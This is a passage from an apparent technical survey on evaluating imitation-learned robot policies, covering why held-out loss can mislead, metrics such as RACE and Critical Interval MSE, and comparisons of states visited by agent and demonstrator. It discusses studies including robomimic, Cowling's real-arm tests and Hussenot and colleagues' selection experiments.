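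These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they don't show that a typical robot arm behaves this way. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, which also had continuous actions, errors did not grow with the length of the run. Engineers therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a small held-out error is reassuring on their robot, and have to compare held-out scores with actual performance.

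### Robomimic: the lowest loss and the best policy

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic software and datasets, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved *checkpoints*, copies of the policy at regular points during training, and ran each one 50 times in simulation. They then compared the checkpoint that had the lowest held-out loss, which they call validation loss, to the one that succeeded most often.

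One test held out 30% of the demonstrations, to rule out that the validation set was too small. In the Square task, where a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time, while the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time. In Transport, where two arms move a hammer between containers, the figures were 0.7% and 64.0%. Picking the best of many checkpoints after the fact slightly overstates its success rate, but that can't explain gaps of this size.

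The loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of up to 2,000 (an epoch here is a fixed number of training updates). It then rose, often substantially, while the success rate continued to improve. Stopping training at the lowest loss, as is standard in supervised learning, would have produced a nearly useless robot.

Mandlekar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people want from the robot. A difference between how their policies were scored and how they were run may have contributed. The policies predicted a spread around each likely action, and the loss heavily penalises a spread that is too narrow, but the robot acted using a tiny fixed spread instead of the learned one. A policy could therefore become overconfident, and get a worse loss, without acting any worse.

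### Cowling's comparison on a real arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) ran a similar comparison on a low-cost physical arm. The arm had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$) on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations, and reported results from 930 runs on the robot.

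The loss functions of these policies are not comparable, so Cowling also measured *action error*, the average absolute difference between a policy's actions and the demonstrated ones. The study relates this error to success rate using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of −1 means that lower error always goes with a higher success rate, 0 means no relationship, and +1 means that lower error always goes with a lower success rate.

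Within each kind of policy, the correlation between prediction error and success rate ranged from −0.23 to −0.88. These correlations mostly reflect how many demonstrations the policy had trained on, since more data lowered the error and raised the success rate. Cowling simulated what the correlation would be if the error carried no information beyond the number of demonstrations. The simulated values were −0.89 for ACT and −0.62 for SmolVLA, close to the observed −0.88 and −0.68. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. This is not very strong evidence, since most checkpoints had only ten runs each, too few to detect small differences in success.

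Across different kinds of policy, ranking by lowest action error nearly reversed the ranking by success rate. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between action error and success rate was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured the error. The policies predict different numbers of steps before taking a new observation, and errors grow with distance into the future. ACT's score covered 100 steps, SmolVLA's and $\pi_{0.5}$'s covered 50, and Diffusion Policy's covered only 24, which made Diffusion Policy look better. The rank correlation also covers only five items, and two of them are Diffusion Policy, with and without an edit to its training data. I would put little weight on the figure of +0.90 itself.

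Only SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared fairly. At 200 demonstrations their prediction errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%.

### The arm that never starts

Failing to start was the most common failure in Cowling's study. It happened in 96% of runs for Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings and 47% for SmolVLA, but in none for ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually.

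A tendency to stay still can even improve a policy's score on held-out demonstrations. The recordings began with a short pause before the demonstrator's first movement, and during that pause the correct prediction is to stay still. A policy that has learned to stay still whenever the arm is at rest therefore predicts those frames correctly. Researchers have seen a similar "inertia problem" in driving systems that stop and then do not start again.

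After Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 34 of 70 runs, up from 2 of 40. Its held-out error got slightly worse, but the two error figures are not strictly comparable because the edited recordings contain different frames.

Besides the pauses, dim lighting was a cause, since the room was darker during the robot runs than during the demonstrations. Under brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out demonstrations from the original recording sessions can't reveal a problem with new lighting either.

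Held-out error predicted success much better once the arm was moving, with a correlation of −0.81 among runs in which SmolVLA's arm started. To test offline whether a policy will start the arm, Cowling suggests showing it the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody knows yet how well this test would predict failures to start.

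### Loss and action error can disagree

Cowling also found that the loss can mislead even as a measure of how well a policy predicts actions. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss rose to between two and five times its starting value during training. Meanwhile, the action error stayed level when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

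These policies learn to remove noise that the training program has added to demonstrations. The loss averages the denoising error over every noise level, but the robot uses only the action left at the end of the process. Cowling's explanation is that long training pulls the denoised output at every noise level towards actions from the training set. On a new demonstration, many of the intermediate outputs are then confidently wrong, even as the final action improves.

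Validation loss is sometimes a better measure than action error. In the simulations in *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026), validation loss on held-out demonstrations ranked checkpoints moderately well, while the squared error of the actions tended slightly to rank worse checkpoints above better ones. Neither measure seems safe to use without checking it against real runs for the policy and task in question.

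### Critical Interval MSE: scoring the moments that matter

Averaging prediction error over a whole run gives every moment the same weight. When a gripper moves a bottle, for example, it has to close in the right place, but it can then take many routes through the air. The movement after the grasp takes up more of the recording and varies more between runs, so it accounts for most of the average error.

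Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, propose a measure that ignores the unimportant parts (MSE stands for mean squared error). It has four steps:

1. A vision-language model watches each held-out demonstration and marks the critical stretches. These are the moments when the robot handles an object, needs precision near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky.
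2. The engineer processes the policy's predictions as the robot would in use. For example, many robots average overlapping chunks of predicted actions to get smoother movement.
3. An algorithm called dynamic time warping lines up the predicted actions with the demonstrated ones, allowing small differences in timing. A policy that closes the gripper a fraction of a second late then gets only a small penalty, or none.
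4. The final score is the median squared error over the critical stretches.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 27 simulated policies that differed in design, size, training time and amount of data. The new measure had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error over the whole run. The improvement was largest among five policies that differed only in amount of training data. Ordinary error ranked these policies almost exactly backwards (+0.90), while the new measure had a correlation of −0.70. Experiments with a real robot arm on four tasks gave similar results.

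However, ordinary prediction error perfectly ranked five checkpoints from a single training run, as did the new measure. In robomimic, using prediction error to choose among checkpoints from a run worked very poorly. This suggests that success with one policy and dataset is little reason to trust prediction error with another.

The new measure also did better when the test conditions differed from training. On five tasks the policies had not been trained on, its correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.36 for ordinary error. But Huang and colleagues used held-out demonstrations of those tasks, so somebody still had to anticipate the new conditions and record demonstrations in them.

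Scoring only the critical moments would probably not detect an arm that never starts moving. The pause before the first movement is not critical by these criteria, and every critical stretch begins with the arm already where the demonstrator put it.

### RACE: tolerating small errors and discounting what follows large ones

Kim and colleagues identify two problems with an average error. It penalises deviations that would not have mattered, and it gives full weight to predictions that come after a serious mistake, although the robot would probably never have reached those states. Their method, RACE, scores each held-out run as follows:

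1. At each step, measure how far the predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones. Do this separately for different kinds of movement, such as translation and rotation, because they have different units.
2. Find similar states elsewhere in the held-out runs, and see how much the actions there differ from one another. Use this to set a threshold for how much deviation is acceptable. The threshold is strict where successful runs agree, as when placing an object precisely, and loose where they vary.
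3. Give the step a score of 1 if the deviation $\delta$ is within the threshold $\eta$. Otherwise the score is $e^{-(\delta/\eta - 1)}$, so a deviation of twice the threshold scores about 0.37. Combine the scores for the different kinds of movement in a way that gives the worst ones more weight.
4. Multiply the scores together as the run goes on, so that a bad step lowers the value of every later step.
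5. Average these running products over the run, and then over all the held-out runs.

For example, suppose a policy stays within the threshold on nine steps of a ten-step run with one kind of movement, and deviates by twice the threshold on the other step. The run scores 0.94 if that step is the last and 0.43 if it is the second. A plain average of the step scores would be 0.94 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks, with 12 checkpoints from each training run and 200 trials per checkpoint. They reversed the sign of the error measures, so a correlation of +1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives the average rank correlation with success for three sources of held-out runs, all of which were successful.

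| Source of the held-out runs | RACE | Validation loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Runs by another trained policy | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Runs by that policy with noise added | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 |

With ordinary demonstrations, RACE's advantage over validation loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.01 to 0.93. The advantage is much clearer when the held-out runs come from another policy. Using demonstrations, RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in only 44% of training runs, compared with 31% for validation loss, but the best one was in its top five 95% of the time. RACE is therefore useful for deciding which checkpoints to try on a robot.

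Policies with similar average error can have very different success rates. Kim and colleagues took a policy for putting a lid on a box and added either a little noise to its actions throughout the run or more noise only at the critical moment when the robot aligns the lid. Both changes raised the mean squared error by about 2.5%, but the constant noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while the noise during alignment lowered it by 40. RACE's score fell by 1.4% with the constant noise and by 53% with the noise during alignment.

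RACE also ranked checkpoints better than the alternatives in 1,800 trials on a real robot arm. With a diffusion policy, validation loss and squared error ranked the checkpoints largely backwards. With $\pi_{0.5}$, they ranked them moderately well, but not as well as RACE.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the thresholds. On four of the simulated tasks, removing them cut RACE's correlation from 0.76 to 0.31, while replacing the running product with a plain average cut it to 0.63. The method needs some tuning, since its average correlation across all eight tasks was 0.80 with settings chosen for each task and 0.69 with the same settings for every task.

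RACE may not do enough to penalize a policy that never starts moving the arm. If the held-out runs begin with a pause, similar states at the start include some where the demonstrator waited and others where they moved. The threshold could then be too loose in those states to catch a policy that stays still. Kim and colleagues tested RACE with pauses in the held-out runs and found that it still ranked checkpoints well, but they did not report on policies that failed to start.

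They also acknowledge that variation among successful runs is only a stand-in for what a policy can recover from. RACE ranks policies but doesn't estimate how often each will succeed, so the best-ranked policy may still fail most of the time.

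## Comparing the states the agent and the demonstrator visit

Held-out demonstrations contain only states that the demonstrator reached. To find out which states the agent reaches, engineers have to run it, record them and compare them with those in the demonstrations. In Cowling's study, four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds had held-out action errors within about 1% of each other, but their arms left the rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten runs. Comparing visited states would easily distinguish these copies, because an arm that never starts spends the whole run in a position where the demonstrators only paused.

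Comparing the states that the agent and the demonstrator visit gives direct evidence of whether the agent behaves like the demonstrator when it runs on its own. The comparison requires no reward function, so engineers can use it on tasks without a reliable measure of success.

### The occupancy measure

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Later visits usually count for less, by the same discount factor $\gamma$ that applies to rewards. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, define it as

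$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the chance that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from 0. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes $\rho_\pi$ a probability distribution by scaling its values to add up to 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the parcel robot, starting in the south-west corner, gets the parcel in eight moves and is treated as staying put after that. The starting cell gets 10% of the weight, the next cell 9%, the third 8.1%, and so on. The finished state gets the remaining 43%.

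Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on an older result that only one policy fits a given occupancy measure. To recover it, divide the weight on each action by the total weight on its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

An agent with exactly the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator therefore has the same action probabilities in every state they visit. In a state they never visit, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the action probabilities are undefined. The result also assumes that both policies depend only on the current state, which is often not true of human demonstrators.

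### From visits to returns

The expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. For a demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ and a learned policy $\hat\pi$, the gap in return is therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a) - \rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the agent, and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the *total variation distance*,

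$$D_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a) - \rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\right|,$$

which is 0 for identical visits and 1 for visits with nothing in common. The half is there because the places where the demonstrator goes more often exactly balance those where the agent does. The same argument works with the two policies swapped, so

$$\left|J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\right| \le \frac{D_{TV}}{1-\gamma}.$$

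With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the distance is 0.05, the returns differ by at most 5. If runs have a fixed length $T$ and every step counts equally, $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound holds for every reward that depends only on the recorded states and actions, so the teachers don't have to write down their reward. If the recordings leave out something the teachers care about, such as whether the parcel was damaged, the bound does not cover it.

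Because the bound allows for the worst possible reward, it is often much larger than the gap under the real one. Suppose the demonstrator always goes east and then north, while the robot goes north and then east. Their paths share only the first and last cells, and the total variation distance is 0.57. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound allows a gap of 5.7 between their returns, yet both earn exactly 0.48. Even a distance of 0.05 would allow a gap of 0.5, which is more than the demonstrator earns. A large distance is therefore a reason to look at the runs, but it may reflect a harmless difference in style.

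A small distance is more informative, but it shows only that the agent is close to the demonstrator, bad habits included.

### Counting visits

On a small grid, an engineer can estimate the occupancy measure by counting how often the robot visits each cell. A heat map of these counts often makes a problem obvious. For example, if the teachers recorded only the route along the southern and eastern edges, a robot that turns north too early will show up as colour in the middle of the floor.

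Noise in the visit counts makes two policies look further apart, on average, than they are. If two identical policies each make 100 independent visits, each equally likely to fall in any of 24 cells, the total variation distance between their visit frequencies will average about 0.27. With 10,000 visits each, it falls to about 0.03. Successive steps in a run are not independent, so a few long runs contain less information than their number of steps suggests.

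Counting visits becomes unreliable when a state has many dimensions. Cowling's arm has six joints, so dividing each joint's range into ten intervals gives a million boxes, without including the balls. The 25 held-out demonstrations contain only 13,372 frames. Even with 10,000 equally likely boxes, two identical policies with 1,000 visits each would appear about 0.91 apart.

Engineers therefore tend to map a few chosen features, such as gripper position. This makes the counts usable but can hide the failure the engineers are looking for. For example, the map of gripper position is the same whether an arm carries a bottle to a shelf or makes the same movement with an empty gripper.

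The runs must also start from similar situations. Cowling tested the arm on ten standard ball placements, while the balls in the demonstrations started all over the camera's field of view. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would have visited somewhat different states in those tests.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

An engineer can also compare the two without counting visits, by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon used this idea in a training method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL alternates between improving the classifier, which they call a discriminator, and using reinforcement learning to train the agent to visit state-action pairs that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. They did not try to match the recorded visits exactly, because most state-action pairs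 never appear in a finite set of demonstrations, and an agent that matched exactly could never visit those pairs.

Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the output of a perfect classifier, which is

$$c(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a) + \rho_{\hat\pi}(s,a)}.$$

An optimal classifier outputs 0.75 for a state-action pair that the demonstrator visits three times as often as the agent, and 0.5 for every pair when the two occupancy measures match. Its loss also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

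Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of it. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, in which a simple arm has to reach a target.

To evaluate a finished agent, an engineer can train a new classifier to tell the agent's states from the demonstrator's, then test it on runs it has not seen. With equal numbers of examples from the agent and the demonstrator, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + D_{TV})/2$, where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two state distributions. At a distance of 0.05, the best possible accuracy is only 52.5%. If a classifier reaches 60% on a large number of new runs, the distance is at least about 0.2.

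Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, since the agent and the demonstrator may visit the same states equally often, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. This is a serious limitation, because the bound on return requires an upper bound on the distance between the two state distributions, and a classifier can provide only a lower bound.

With few demonstrations, a classifier can memorise them, so that it tells any agent apart from the demonstrator on the training data but does poorly on new runs. GAIL has a similar problem. In *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, Kim and Park found that its performance dropped sharply on several tasks when demonstrations were scarce. They suspect that the classifier saw too few examples of the expert compared with the agent, and that the two sets of states overlapped too little to give the agent a useful signal.

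A classifier given camera images may also succeed for reasons unrelated to behaviour. In Cowling's study, the light was about 500 lux during the demonstrations but between 117 and 394 lux during the robot's runs. A classifier could probably separate the two sets of images by brightness alone.

To handle images, Rafailov and colleagues train a model that compresses the history of images and actions into a short list of numbers, then compare the agent with the expert using those numbers. They prove that if the two match closely in these numbers, they match at least as closely in the underlying states, provided the numbers keep all the information about the state that the history contains. An engineer can't easily check this condition, and if the model discarded a small but important object, the comparison would miss any difference in how the agent and the expert treat it.

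### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kim and Park avoid training a classifier by comparing the samples directly. They need a function $k(x,y)$, called a kernel, that scores the similarity of two state-action pairs. They use

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For agent samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and demonstrator samples $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

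$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Suppose the demonstrator spends half the time at A and half at B, the agent is always at A, and the similarity of A and B is 0.1. The averages are 1 within the agent's visits, 0.55 within the demonstrator's, and 0.55 between the two. The result is $1 + 0.55 - 1.1 = 0.45$. With this kernel and unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

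The comparison depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth. If it is very small, every state resembles only itself and all agents look different from the demonstrator, while a very large bandwidth makes all states look alike. Kim and Park set it to the median squared distance between pairs of samples, and add a second kernel with a bandwidth taken from the expert's samples alone. In a high-dimensional space, though, most pairs of samples can be about equally far apart, and then no bandwidth separates them well.

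An agent trained to minimise this discrepancy did about as well as GAIL or better on the same nine tasks, and up to 41% better when demonstrations were scarce. Kim and Park also recommend the discrepancy for monitoring how well an agent is imitating. However, a small discrepancy limits the gap in return only for rewards that vary smoothly in the way the kernel assumes.

### Wasserstein distance

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains the Wasserstein distance in terms of moving dirt. The agent's visits are piles of dirt, and the demonstrator's visits are holes of the same total volume. The distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of dirt times how far it moves. If the agent spends equal time in cells 0, 1 and 2 of a corridor, and the demonstrator in cells 1, 2 and 3, the distance is 1, because the visits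 must move one cell on average. The total variation distance for the same visits is one third, and would stay the same if cell 3 were much farther away.

The training method PWIL rewards the agent for keeping a small Wasserstein distance between its state-action pairs and the demonstrator's. Calculating this distance exactly requires the whole run, so during the run PWIL matches each new agent pair to the nearest demonstrator pairs that are not yet fully matched. The resulting estimate is never smaller than the true distance. Engineers evaluating a finished agent have complete runs, so they can calculate the distance exactly or approximate it more closely.

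When Dadashi and colleagues removed the limit on how much dirt each hole could hold, the agent could score well by staying indefinitely anywhere the expert had been, and performance fell significantly on three of six tasks. Under this scoring, an arm that never left its rest position would also do well, since every demonstration passes through that position.

The method needs a sensible measure of the distance between two states. Dadashi and colleagues scaled each dimension by how much it varied in the demonstrations. Without this scaling, performance dropped significantly on every task but one. Straight-line distance can be misleading even when it is scaled well. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a state that is close to the expert's state but from which the agent cannot reach it. On the parcel floor, this might be a cell on the other side of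 a wall from the expert's.

A small Wasserstein distance limits the gap in return only if nearby states have similar rewards. A car that crosses a stop line at walking pace is close to a stopped car by most distance measures, but a regulator passes only the stopped car.

PWIL's results give some reason to think that the Wasserstein distance tracks performance. PWIL had a smaller distance and a higher return than an improved version of GAIL on three of six tasks, and a larger distance and a lower return on one. On the other two, the methods differed on one measure and were about equal on the other.

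### Comparing one half of the demonstrations with the other

None of these measures has a natural threshold for a good match. A distance of 0.3 might mean that the agent behaves differently from the demonstrator, or it might reflect ordinary variation between runs.

As a baseline, the engineer can split the demonstrations in half, for example 40 into two groups of 20, and measure the distance between the halves. Each run should stay whole, since neighbouring frames from one run are nearly identical and dividing them between the halves would make the halves look too similar. Repeating the split many times shows how much the distance varies by chance. The engineer then runs the agent 20 times from similar starting situations and measures the distance between these runs and random groups of 20 demonstrations.

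Suppose the halves of the demonstrations are usually between 0.25 and 0.35 apart. An agent at 0.5 differs from the demonstrations more than they differ from each other. An agent at 0.3 passes, but the noise could still hide a true difference of 0.05, which in the earlier example allows a loss of 5 points out of 100. With only five demonstrations, each half contains two or three runs, so almost any agent could pass.

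If several people gave the demonstrations, splitting them by person is also useful, because the agent may differ from the group no more than its members differ from one another. The classifier method needs the same check. If a classifier can tell one random half of the demonstrations from the other on unseen runs, the procedure has a fault, such as frames from the same run on both sides of the split.

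### Which measures pick good agents?

The largest comparison of these measures is by Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five involving locomotion and four a robot hand. For each task they used behaviour cloning, a relative of GAIL, and PWIL, each with 100 hyperparameter settings and five random seeds. They then simulated an engineer who tries 25 settings and has to choose the best agent without seeing the reward, and used the hidden reward to score each choice.

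Hussenot and colleagues compared four measures:

- Action error is the squared difference between the agent's actions and the demonstrator's, in the demonstrator's states.
- State distance is the Wasserstein distance between the states that the agent and the demonstrator visit.
- Unfamiliarity is the average error, over the agent's states, of a network trained to reproduce a fixed random function on the demonstrator's states. The error tends to be higher in states unlike those in the demonstrations.
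- Learned return is the agent's score on the reward that the imitation method itself produced during training.

State distance worked best for all three training methods. Choosing both the method and its settings by state distance produced agents that performed about as well as the demonstrator on average, on both sets of tasks. This also worked better than reusing settings that had worked on other tasks with known rewards.

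Selecting agents by action error worked less well, although in some cases the selected agents reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's performance. It also tended to favour behaviour cloning even when another method was better, presumably because cloning minimises action error directly. Unfamiliarity worked well for locomotion but not for the hand, and learned return was usually the worst. With GAIL-like methods, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so scores from different runs are not comparable.

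State distance worked for cloning and the GAIL-like method, which is particularly useful evidence because PWIL trains its agents to reduce a closely related distance. Testing it on PWIL's agents alone would have been a less independent test.

Choosing agents by their true reward sometimes gave policies that outperformed the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues regard this as an artefact of selection, since all three methods are meant to copy the demonstrator. This result also makes a high return weak evidence that the agent has recovered the demonstrator's policy.

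Hussenot and colleagues ran their experiments only in simulation, with agents that could see the full state and demonstrations that came mostly from capable trained agents. They leave camera images, partial information and poor demonstrations to future work. The locomotion tasks had 11 training demonstrations and the hand tasks 20, with five more held out. Comparing agents with the training demonstrations or the held-out ones made little difference, so they suggest that it may be better to train on all of them. Their results concern choosing the best of several agents, which is easier than establishing that the chosen one is good enough.

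Cowling's later study on a real arm fits their doubts about action error, which ranked different kinds of policy almost backwards. Cowling measured the distance from each of the ball's ten test placements to the nearest placement in the smallest training set, which had 12 demonstrations, but did not compare the states the arm visited during its runs. The two furthest placements, at 60 and 38 millimetres, had the lowest success rates, 22% and 25% across all policies. The easiest, at 9 millimetres, had a success rate of 45%. The correlation between distance and success was −0.63, but with only ten placements it could be chance ($p = 0.053$). With 200 demonstrations, every placement was close to a training example, and distance no longer predicted failure.

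### Matching states without matching actions

Hussenot and colleagues' measure does not use actions. Sometimes an engineer can't use them because they weren't recorded. A video, for example, shows where a person's hand went but not the forces behind the movement.

An agent can visit the same states as the demonstrator and still act differently in them. For example, if one robot patrols a loop of corridors clockwise and another patrols it anticlockwise, both starting at random points, they visit every cell equally often but always move in opposite directions.

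Comparing *transitions*, meaning pairs of successive states, would reveal this difference. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, work out what transitions still miss. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and assume that the agent and the demonstrator have the same body and surroundings. They prove that

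$$D_{KL}(s,a) = D_{KL}(s,s') + D_{KL}(a \mid s,s').$$

The left side is the difference in states and actions. The first term on the right is the difference in transitions, and the second is the difference in which action produced a given transition. The second term is zero if only one action could have produced each transition. On the parcel floor, a robot that moves up one cell must have gone north, so we can infer the action from the transition. But a robot hand can reach the same pose through many combinations of forces, some of which might crush what it is holding.

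It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues from the properties of robot dynamics that the two kinds of matching are almost equivalent, even when several actions can cause the same transition. PWIL also learned useful behaviour on all six tasks without access to the expert's actions. But neither result is enough if the teacher cares about the actions themselves, for example because of how much energy those actions use.

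Requiring both states and actions to match can cause false alarms. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) shows that an agent cannot match both if the same action has different effects for it and for the demonstrator. If the agent matches the demonstrator's actions in each state, it follows the demonstrator's policy, but the different effects lead it to different states. Burnwal and colleagues note that a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor can change the effects of a robot's actions. An engineer who finds a mismatch should therefore check for such changes before concluding that the learned policy is wrong.

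### Two junctions

An agent can match the demonstrators' states and actions perfectly and still combine its choices differently within a run. Suppose two shelves stand between the robot and the parcel, and every route passes through a single cell between the shelves. Half the demonstrators pass both shelves on the left and half pass both on the right, so at each shelf half go left and half go right.

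An agent that chooses afresh at each shelf, with equal probability, has exactly the same visit counts. Its routes are different:

| Route | Demonstrators | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 50% | 25% |
| Left, right | 0% | 25% |
| Right, left | 0% | 25% |
| Right, right | 50% | 25% |

Half of the agent's runs follow a route that no demonstrator took. If the demonstrators wanted the robot to keep to one side so that people could predict its path, it fails in half its runs, even though its state and action visits match theirs perfectly on every measure.

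This is consistent with the result that only one policy fits an occupancy measure, because that result covers policies that depend only on the current state. The demonstrators also remember, or already know, which side they are on. The agent follows the one memoryless policy that fits their visits. Methods that match occupancy measures, including maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, will tend to find that policy.

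The solution is to compare longer pieces of behaviour. If the recorded state at the second shelf includes the robot's earlier turn, the distance between the agent and the demonstrators there is 0.5. Comparing whole routes also works, and the log-loss guarantee described earlier applies to whole trajectories. However, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of junctions, and in the worst case so does the amount of data needed to compare them.

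### Matching the spread of returns

The same gap affects risk. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a task in which the demonstrator first receives a random reward of 0 or 1. Both outcomes lead to the same final state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The demonstrator takes the rewarded action only if the first reward was 0, so its total reward is always 1.

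A memoryless agent that matches the demonstrator's visits takes each final action half the time. Its return also averages 1, but it is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. The agent satisfies the bound on average return perfectly, even though it gambles and the demonstrator was cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prove that no memoryless policy can do better here, since the Wasserstein distance between any such policy's returns and the demonstrator's is at least 0.5.

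Their alternative, *return distribution matching*, requires the agent to reproduce the full distribution of the demonstrator's returns. They show that the agent can do this knowing only the current state, the time step and the total reward so far.

They tested the idea on 50 small, randomly generated tasks whose demonstrators had a memory. With 10,000 demonstrations, the returns from ordinary cloning were still an average Wasserstein distance of 0.068 from the demonstrator's, hardly better than with 300. A version that also tracked the reward so far reduced the distance to 0.005. When the demonstrators had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better, because the extra information made the policy harder to learn.

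An engineer who has a trusted reward function can compare histograms of returns as well as average returns with little extra work. Without a trusted reward function, the method is not yet practical. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough to estimate the distribution of returns for *every* possible reward at once, but they do not have an efficient way to find an agent that matches all of these distributions. Their analysis also covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions.

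### Where nobody goes

All of these comparisons depend on the situations in which the demonstrator and the agent are run. For the corner-seeking robot described earlier, the distance is zero, and the guarantee of equal return holds as long as the parcel stays in its usual corner.

Adding a few unusual runs may not help much. Suppose the parcel is somewhere else in one run out of a hundred, for both the demonstrators and the robot. The corner-seeking robot can differ from them only in that run, so the total variation distance is at most 0.01. This is well below the 0.03 that noise alone produced between identical policies with 10,000 visits to 24 cells. But an engineer who compares only the runs with a moved parcel would easily see the difference.

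## Running the agent and judging what it does

Engineers usually test a robot by running it a few dozen times and counting the successes. In each run, called a *rollout*, the learned policy chooses the actions and continues from the states they produce. Unlike held-out demonstrations, rollouts can reveal compounding errors and arms that never start moving. But a success count depends on where the runs start, has a wide margin of error, and doesn't show how the agent reached the goal.

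### Which situations the success rate describes

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) define a policy's success rate as an average over a distribution of starting situations. In one test, a robot had to clean up a spill. With a white towel and a short blue mug, similar to those in its demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of 50 runs. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of 50 runs, so neither figure is its success rate in general.

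Two policies can also look equal when tested from one set of starts but differ when tested from another. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had 34 people teach a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations; the other half also gave written instructions, which a language model used to design the policy's structure. From an ordinary start on the training track, the two groups' cars had similar average speeds, 49.6 and 51.5. On new tracks, from awkward starts and with noise added to the steering and pedals, the cars taught with instructions were 8 to 11 faster on the same scale.

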